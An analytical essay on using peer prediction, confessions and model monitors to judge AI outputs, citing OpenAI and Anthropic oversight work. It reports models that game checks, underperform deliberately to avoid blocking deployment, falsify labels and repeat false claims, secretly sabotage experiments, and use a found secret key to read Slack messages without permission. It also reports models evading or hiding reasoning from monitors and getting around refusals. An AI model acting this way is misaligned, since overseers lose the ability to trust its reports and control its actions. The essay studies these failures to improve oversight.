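Earlier work applied peer prediction to text written by people. The original method of Miller and colleagues requires the operator to know the probability of one report given another, which is impractical for essays. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to estimate this probability. A reviewer of a research paper earns the log of the probability that the model assigns to another reviewer's text, given the first reviewer's text.

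Careful, honest reviewing is provably an approximate equilibrium if the model's estimates are accurate enough. Scaling up the payments to compensate reviewers for their effort also magnifies the effect of the model's errors. With a multiplier of 20 and an error of 0.1, a reviewer might gain up to 2 by being lazy or dishonest.

Two reviews can also resemble each other because both repeat the paper's abstract. A second version of the rule therefore gives the model the abstract before it makes its prediction, so a review that only restates the abstract adds nothing to the prediction. Both versions first have another model rewrite the reviews in a standard format to remove differences in style. Like grouping items by a known feature, these steps remove only the influences the operator has thought of.

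Lu and colleagues tested the rules on 300 papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2020. Replacing one human review with one from GPT-4 lowered the average score the rules assigned, and using GPT-3.5 lowered it further. The version of the rules that used the paper's abstract penalized machine-written reviews more heavily. The other reviews were always human, so the test doesn't show what happens when every reviewer submits a machine-written review.

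### Grading without a reference answer

*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) adapts this approach to evaluate models. Its measure, GEM, resembles the score that Qiu and colleagues use. GEM measures how much the log probability of a reference review rises after the scorer reads the review under evaluation. The reference doesn't have to be correct or complete. A variant, GEM-S, also gives the scorer the abstract.

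On about 180 student reviews of project proposals, the rank correlation with an instructor's grades was 0.43 for GEM and 0.48 for GEM-S. Without the rewriting step that removes style, the correlation was 0.30. Having GPT-4o grade the reviews directly gave a slightly higher correlation, 0.54, but that method was easier to manipulate. The table shows how changes to conference reviews affected their scores, in standard deviations.

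| Change to the review | GPT-4o as judge | GEM | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| Delete them and have GPT-4o fill the gaps | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| Substitute a review based only on the abstract | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 |
| Have GPT-4o rephrase it | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Add meaningless sentences | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

The direct judge was better at detecting missing sentences, but it preferred reviews by a model that hadn't read the paper, whereas GEM and GEM-S penalized them. This is good evidence that comparing reviews can catch superficial work that a capable judge misses, although nobody had trained a model to raise its GEM score.

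A scorer with 8 billion parameters was nearly as good as one with 70 billion, and their rankings had a correlation of about 0.9. But GPT-4o had already rewritten the reviews, which made the small scorer's task easier.

The ranking changed more when Xu and colleagues changed the information given to the scorer in advance. Several large models outscored human reviewers on GEM, and on GEM-S when the scorer received the abstract. When the scorer also received the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had stated, human reviewers ranked first. Much of the models' lead apparently came from repeating the authors' own points.

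The method also depends on where the references come from. Xu and colleagues warn that if GPT-4o wrote all the references, GPT-4o might unfairly receive the highest score. The danger is growing as more reviewers use language models, because a new model that makes an original criticism could score lower than one that repeats common criticisms.

### Putting the scores to work

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses peer prediction to reward the judges instead of the producer. The producer model writes answers, and several other models judge each answer as correct or incorrect. The majority verdict guides the producer, and each judge gets a higher reward when its verdicts are informative about the other judges' verdicts.

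For each pair of judges, the rule counts how often they give each combination of verdicts. Suppose that on ten answers they both say "correct" four times, both say "incorrect" four times, and disagree once in each direction. The result is (4 × 4) − (1 × 1), or 15. If both always say "correct", it is (10 × 0) − (0 × 0), or zero. The payment is the product of the results from two separate batches. If the counts are the same in both batches, the informative judges earn 225 and those who always say "correct" earn nothing.

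Like the multi-task rule, this one overpays copies of one model. Two copies that each give the verdict "correct" half the time would score 25 on each batch and earn 25 × 25 = 625, whether or not their verdicts were right. Chen and colleagues use different models as judges, though these may still make the same mistakes.

They report that the method improved factual accuracy by more than 10% over existing methods, and that models with 7 billion parameters could match or beat models with 65 billion. Some of the improvement may come from taking a majority vote among several models. The design also keeps each judge close to its starting behavior, which the theory assumes is roughly truthful, so the judges have little room to find dishonest strategies that earn higher rewards.

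Independent replications of the results from Qiu and colleagues are hard to find. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, tested a related method with three models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. The models answer a mathematics problem in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and the last answer serves as the group's. Each earlier answer gets a score, r, for how much it raises the log probability of the group's answer. The model that wrote it then trains on its own answer with a weight of

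1 / (1 + e^(r/3)).

Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three tests. The models had trained on the test questions, though without the answers.

It is unclear how much the peer prediction score contributed. An answer with r = 3, which points toward the group's answer, gets a weight of 0.27, while one with r = −3, which points away from it, gets 0.73. Feng and colleagues intend the larger weight as a correction. But training on an answer normally makes a model more likely to repeat it, so the formula as published seems to reinforce most strongly the answers that helped least. The improvement could come from other parts of the method, such as training the last model on an answer it wrote after seeing the others. Feng and colleagues report that ordinary self-training and training on majority votes don't explain the gains.

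### Consistency within one model

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compares a model's answers with one another instead of with those of peers. Its method, *internal coherence maximization*, searches for a set of labels that don't contradict one another and in which each label is easy to predict from the rest.

In the version for large datasets, the model first labels every question. A program then replaces contradictory labels with the most probable consistent ones. Suppose two solutions to a problem give different results, so they can't both be correct, and the model gives the first a 60% chance of being correct and the second a 55% chance. Assuming the two estimates are independent, the chance that only the first is correct is 0.6 × 0.45, or 0.27, compared with 0.22 for only the second and 0.18 for neither, so the program accepts the first.

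The program next divides the questions into groups, keeping related questions together. For each group, it trains a copy of the model on the labels from all the other groups and has that copy relabel the group. It fixes any new contradictions, trains the model on the updated labels and repeats the process. Random errors will probably disappear, as they can in weak-to-strong training.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that this method and several others, including debate, have matched the performance of training on true labels. The paper explains this result in terms of coherence, which is the probability that the pretrained model gives to all of a model's answers taken together. Highly coherent answers have a short description under the pretrained model, so seeking coherence favors simple general rules over a collection of exceptions.

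The method works if what the model learned in pretraining approximates the process that produces the true answers well. It uses no human labels, but it relies on the enormous amount of human writing the model was pretrained on. That makes it promising for drawing out knowledge that a model already has but a weak judge couldn't check.

The method is less promising when the model's errors follow a rule. For example, a model could label every medical claim by whether most people believe it. Those labels might be easy to predict from one another and free of contradictions, and relabeling would then mark as true the few popular myths that the model had correctly rejected.

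## What carries over from paid networks to training AI

Each step in the simple argument from paid networks to AI training is only partly true. The argument is that Bittensor, crowd labor markets and Arena rely on weak judges, that this weakness causes their failures, and that AI developers also rely on weak judges, so training on those judges' scores will fail in the same ways.

### How much weak judges explain

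Subnet 1's reward model fits the argument well because it scored answers written in a certain tone as highly as better answers, and a miner discovered which tone that was.

More skillful judges would not have fixed two other causes of failure. ORO's miners knew every test in advance, and Bittensor and UMA paid their judges for agreeing with the majority.

Gauntlet is a counterexample, because its validators could measure the loss accurately despite having far less computing power than the miners. A judge's general ability therefore matters less than its ability to measure whatever determines the pay.

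### Outmatched judges and busy ones

AI developers rely on some judges who are weaker than the models they judge. A critical forum essay, *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, attributes GPT-4o's excessive flattery to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI had to roll back an update. Users can immediately tell whether an answer is pleasant, but they often can't tell whether it is right.

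AI developers also have judges who don't look at the work. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm people long before its difficulty does. They cite reports that AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They also quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who presumably has the skill to read raw code but says, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

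People who neglect a task can end up without the skill to do it. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments in which using AI to learn a new programming library left developers worse at understanding, reading and debugging code.

Their remedy resembles a gold question for judges. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If those people couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. The audits would expose people who hadn't looked at the work, but they are less useful where nobody understands it. For example, the proposal doesn't require anyone to explain the root causes of a model's behavior.

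### What developers can do that networks can't

A developer controls the supply of tasks and can keep its tests private, so unlike ORO it doesn't need new tests every day. But models may still recognize the tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, describes replaying 54,218 past coding tasks. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible evaluation in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests by the evaluation company Apollo Research, the rate for Astra was 41% to 51%, depending on how long it reasoned. Under the earlier formula, the necessary penalty grows quickly as a producer recognizes more of the audits.

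A developer can also run the same model on the same input many times, changing one detail. A miner would remember the first test, so this comparison wouldn't work on one. OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) ran such a comparison on a version of o3 in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. In one variant of a test, they told the model that a high score would block its deployment, and in the other that a low score would. As training went on, the model reasoned more about being evaluated, but only in the first variant, where it had a reason to underperform.

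Developers can read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. In OpenAI's tests, monitors with access to this reasoning caught misbehavior much better than monitors with access only to actions. This advantage is shrinking. When OpenAI told models to follow an arbitrary rule in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%, for reasoning of similar length. A model that can control its reasoning this well may also be able to hide things in it. When instructed to underperform secretly, Astra could evade monitors designed to catch this. Developers can also look at a model's internal activity, an alternative OpenAI is investigating.

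A developer knows which model wrote each answer, so fake accounts are not a problem. The developer also doesn't have to reward judges for agreeing, so they have no reason to copy one another as Bittensor's validators did. It can test judges on questions with known answers and replace those that do badly.

Penalties are also easier, because a model has no deposit to run out of and the developer can subtract as much reward as it likes. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that training against suspicious reasoning may teach a model to avoid detection. The penalty would then reduce the judge's catch rate, which the penalty depends on.

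### What makes a model harder to judge than a miner

Copies of a model share the same habits, unlike crowd workers, and even models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Copies may also coordinate without communicating, since the same model facing the same choice will tend to choose the same way, whereas miners who want to collude have to find partners and trust them.

Some models have also considered communicating. In a sample of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts at very difficult hacking problems, 43% included speculation about other agents and the possibility of contacting them. For Astra, the figure was under 4%.

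Training also tries far more answers than any worker could, so it is more likely to find loopholes. Suppose some trick fools the judge, but a producer finds it only once in 10,000 attempts. A worker who completes 50 tasks a day would need about 200 days to find it, and would then have to notice why that answer paid so well. A training run that samples ten million answers would find it about 1,000 times, and each success would make the model more likely to use the trick again, even if the model doesn't understand that it is a trick.

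Finally, one bad output can matter more than average quality. A buyer of summaries loses little if one in a thousand is poor, but an agent with access to a company's systems can do serious damage in a single action. In the replay of past coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for behavior that a reasonable user would strongly object to, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, Astra found a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages without asking. At Astra's rate of 34 in 54,218, or 0.06%, a million tasks would produce about 630 such cases, and a judge that was right 99.9% of the time could still miss all of them.

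### Does a trained model respond to incentives?

The theory of payment rules assumes that participants choose their strategies to earn money. A language model receives no money. Instead, training adjusts its parameters so that outputs like those that scored well become more likely.

Qiu and colleagues argue that theorems about honest equilibria still apply to AI training. If the payment becomes the training reward, honesty is a local optimum, meaning that small departures from it lower the score. A model that reasons about how to maximize its score should reach the same conclusion. But whether training settles at that optimum can depend on where it starts.

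In the earlier example of the multi-task rule, judging by a visible feature paid better than judging honestly once more than about 11% of verdicts were based on that feature. Suppose a developer uses this rule to train copies of one model as judges. Training should push the copies toward honesty if they start out relying on the feature for 5% of their verdicts, but toward ignoring quality altogether if they start at 15%, even though honesty is an equilibrium in both cases.

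Schoen and Nitishinskaya provide some evidence that training makes models more responsive to incentives. They studied part of o3's training that came before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of runs in which the model's reasoning mentioned alignment testing rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. The model also reasoned more about rewards and grading in general, and it sometimes searched its surroundings for a grader. But its behavior didn't always change to match. In one test that gave it a chance to falsify a survey, the rate of misbehavior ended close to where it started.

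A forum post, *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, takes a different view. It describes models that cut corners, act embarrassed when someone points it out, and then do it again. A person caught doing this would usually cover it up or become defensive. The post suggests that models lack the coherent motive behind human dishonesty.

If so, a model may not weigh a fine against the gain from cheating. The formulas can still help describe which behavior training reinforces, because that depends on average reward and not on motives. Models do sometimes maintain false claims when questioned. Apollo found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. In response to some follow-up questions, it repeated the false claims or withheld a correction.

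### Rewarding confessions

One way to get honest reports from a model is to reward them separately from its answers. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that can write a confession after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated therefore keeps the reward for its answer and earns a second one for admitting that it cheated. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in.

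The judge of the confession is fallible too, so the model could try to fool it. Barak and colleagues explain why confessing honestly may still earn more reward. Suppose a programming problem is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a hack has a 50% chance of fooling the judge. Hacking then earns more. If denying the hack also has a 50% chance of fooling the judge of the confession, admitting it earns more as long as that judge accepts true confessions more than 50% of the time. That is plausible, because the model can explain exactly how it cheated, so the judge has only one claim to check instead of a whole program.

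OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge became less accurate at spotting failures. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but they became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

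This is encouraging evidence that a weak judge can reward honesty about work it can't grade. But the failure was easy to check once the model had pointed it out. A commenter in the forum discussion *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* objects that a false "this is fine" is as hard to check as the main answer. If the judge accepts 90% of true confessions and 50% of false denials, a model gets more reward by being honest. But a more capable model that can write false denials that pass 95% of the time gets more reward by lying, so the capability gap matters here too.

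On tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all cases. The share of misbehavior it confessed to therefore depends on how often it misbehaved: 89% if it misbehaved in 40% of cases, but only 56% if it misbehaved in 10%. OpenAI attributes most of the missing confessions to genuine confusion, which a reward for honesty can't fix. The tests also gave the model reasons to misbehave in its answer, but not necessarily to lie about it afterward.

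Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after an improved version of the training. On most tests, the trained model was more likely to say clearly that its behavior had broken an instruction. The exception was a test of deliberate underperformance, in which the model learned that a score above 50% would block its deployment. It often admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay below the threshold. Barak and colleagues consider most of these cases borderline, but an overseer would most want to know the motive.

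They also point out that a model may answer the form's questions honestly but not mention problems the form doesn't ask about. Anthropic describes such a case in a simulated AI lab, where Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly undermined an experiment by replacing some of its inputs with zeros, let the run appear successful, and disclosed this only when asked directly.

Models can also make false confessions. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports tests on 14 models with planted quirks. Confession rates varied greatly with the quirk and the wording of the question, and a control model with no planted quirk gave a specific, sinister-sounding confession. An overseer who counts only the true confessions will overestimate how well the method distinguishes models that have a quirk from models that don't.

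Other designs separate honesty from the main task differently. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts an honest persona in an add-on to the model that stays off during normal work, so training the persona can't change the main model's behavior. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to use a reporting tool whenever they covertly misbehaved, which cut GPT-4.1's undetected successful attacks from 56% to 6%.

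### What developers use now

Bodkin and colleagues write that there is "no documented case" of leading AI companies using scalable oversight protocols in production. They cite Kenton and colleagues' work, in which models debated before weaker judges, as an example of progress in limited settings. If "protocols" means methods like that one, OpenAI's account of how it monitors Astra is consistent with the claim. OpenAI mentions confessions there only as one possible way to keep future models monitorable.

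If the term includes any use of AI to help people check AI, the claim is wrong about OpenAI. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) had already shown that trained critic models could help people assess code written by AI. Trębacz (2025) reports in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that a model now reviews every code change OpenAI's developers propose internally. Trębacz calls this "scalable oversight in practice".

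More than 80% of developers' reactions to these reviews are positive. This measures approval more than accuracy, because a developer may be pleased with a review that missed a bug. The reviewer is part of Codex, the same model that writes code, so it may miss the kinds of mistakes Codex makes when writing. Trębacz warns that developers may rely on the reviewer too much and that models may learn to game it.

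OpenAI also uses models to approve actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that allows or refuses a coding agent's requests to act outside its restricted workspace. Previously, the user made that decision. In a later test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a refusal in 5% of runs, and Astra did in none.

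Since Astra's release, OpenAI has monitored all of the model's work that involves tools, both inside the company and for customers. The internal system can alert people, who can stop the work. To test how well a weaker model could do this kind of monitoring, OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol judge Astra. Astra was harder for Sol to monitor than Astra's predecessor was, even when Sol could see everything Astra wrote and did.

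In another test, OpenAI told Astra to sabotage its systems without getting caught. Astra almost never evaded a monitor that had access to everything and was set to flag anything suspicious, but it sometimes avoided triggering the most urgent alert in the system OpenAI actually uses. Catching Astra was easier for the first monitor because OpenAI put little weight on false alarms. A company that investigated every flag from that monitor might need far more staff.

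Anthropic has tried training a strong model on a weaker one's labels at production scale. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had AI agents look for better ways to do this, and the agents outperformed human researchers. But *Automated alignment researchers*, from Anthropic, reports that the agents' best method produced no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4. The agents also repeatedly tried to game the evaluation, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. These examples come from two companies and don't establish what others do.

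OpenAI describes its approach as a set of layers, so that one can catch what another misses. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this depends on the layers failing independently. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together in one case in ten billion if their failures were independent, but in one case in ten if they always failed together. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques, including human feedback, debate and weak-to-strong training, and tentatively concluded that many of the ways they can fail are shared. Their analysis was theoretical, so they couldn't measure how often such failures would coincide. OpenAI's code reviewer, action reviewer and monitors are all language models, so a shared blind spot could let the same mistake through every layer.
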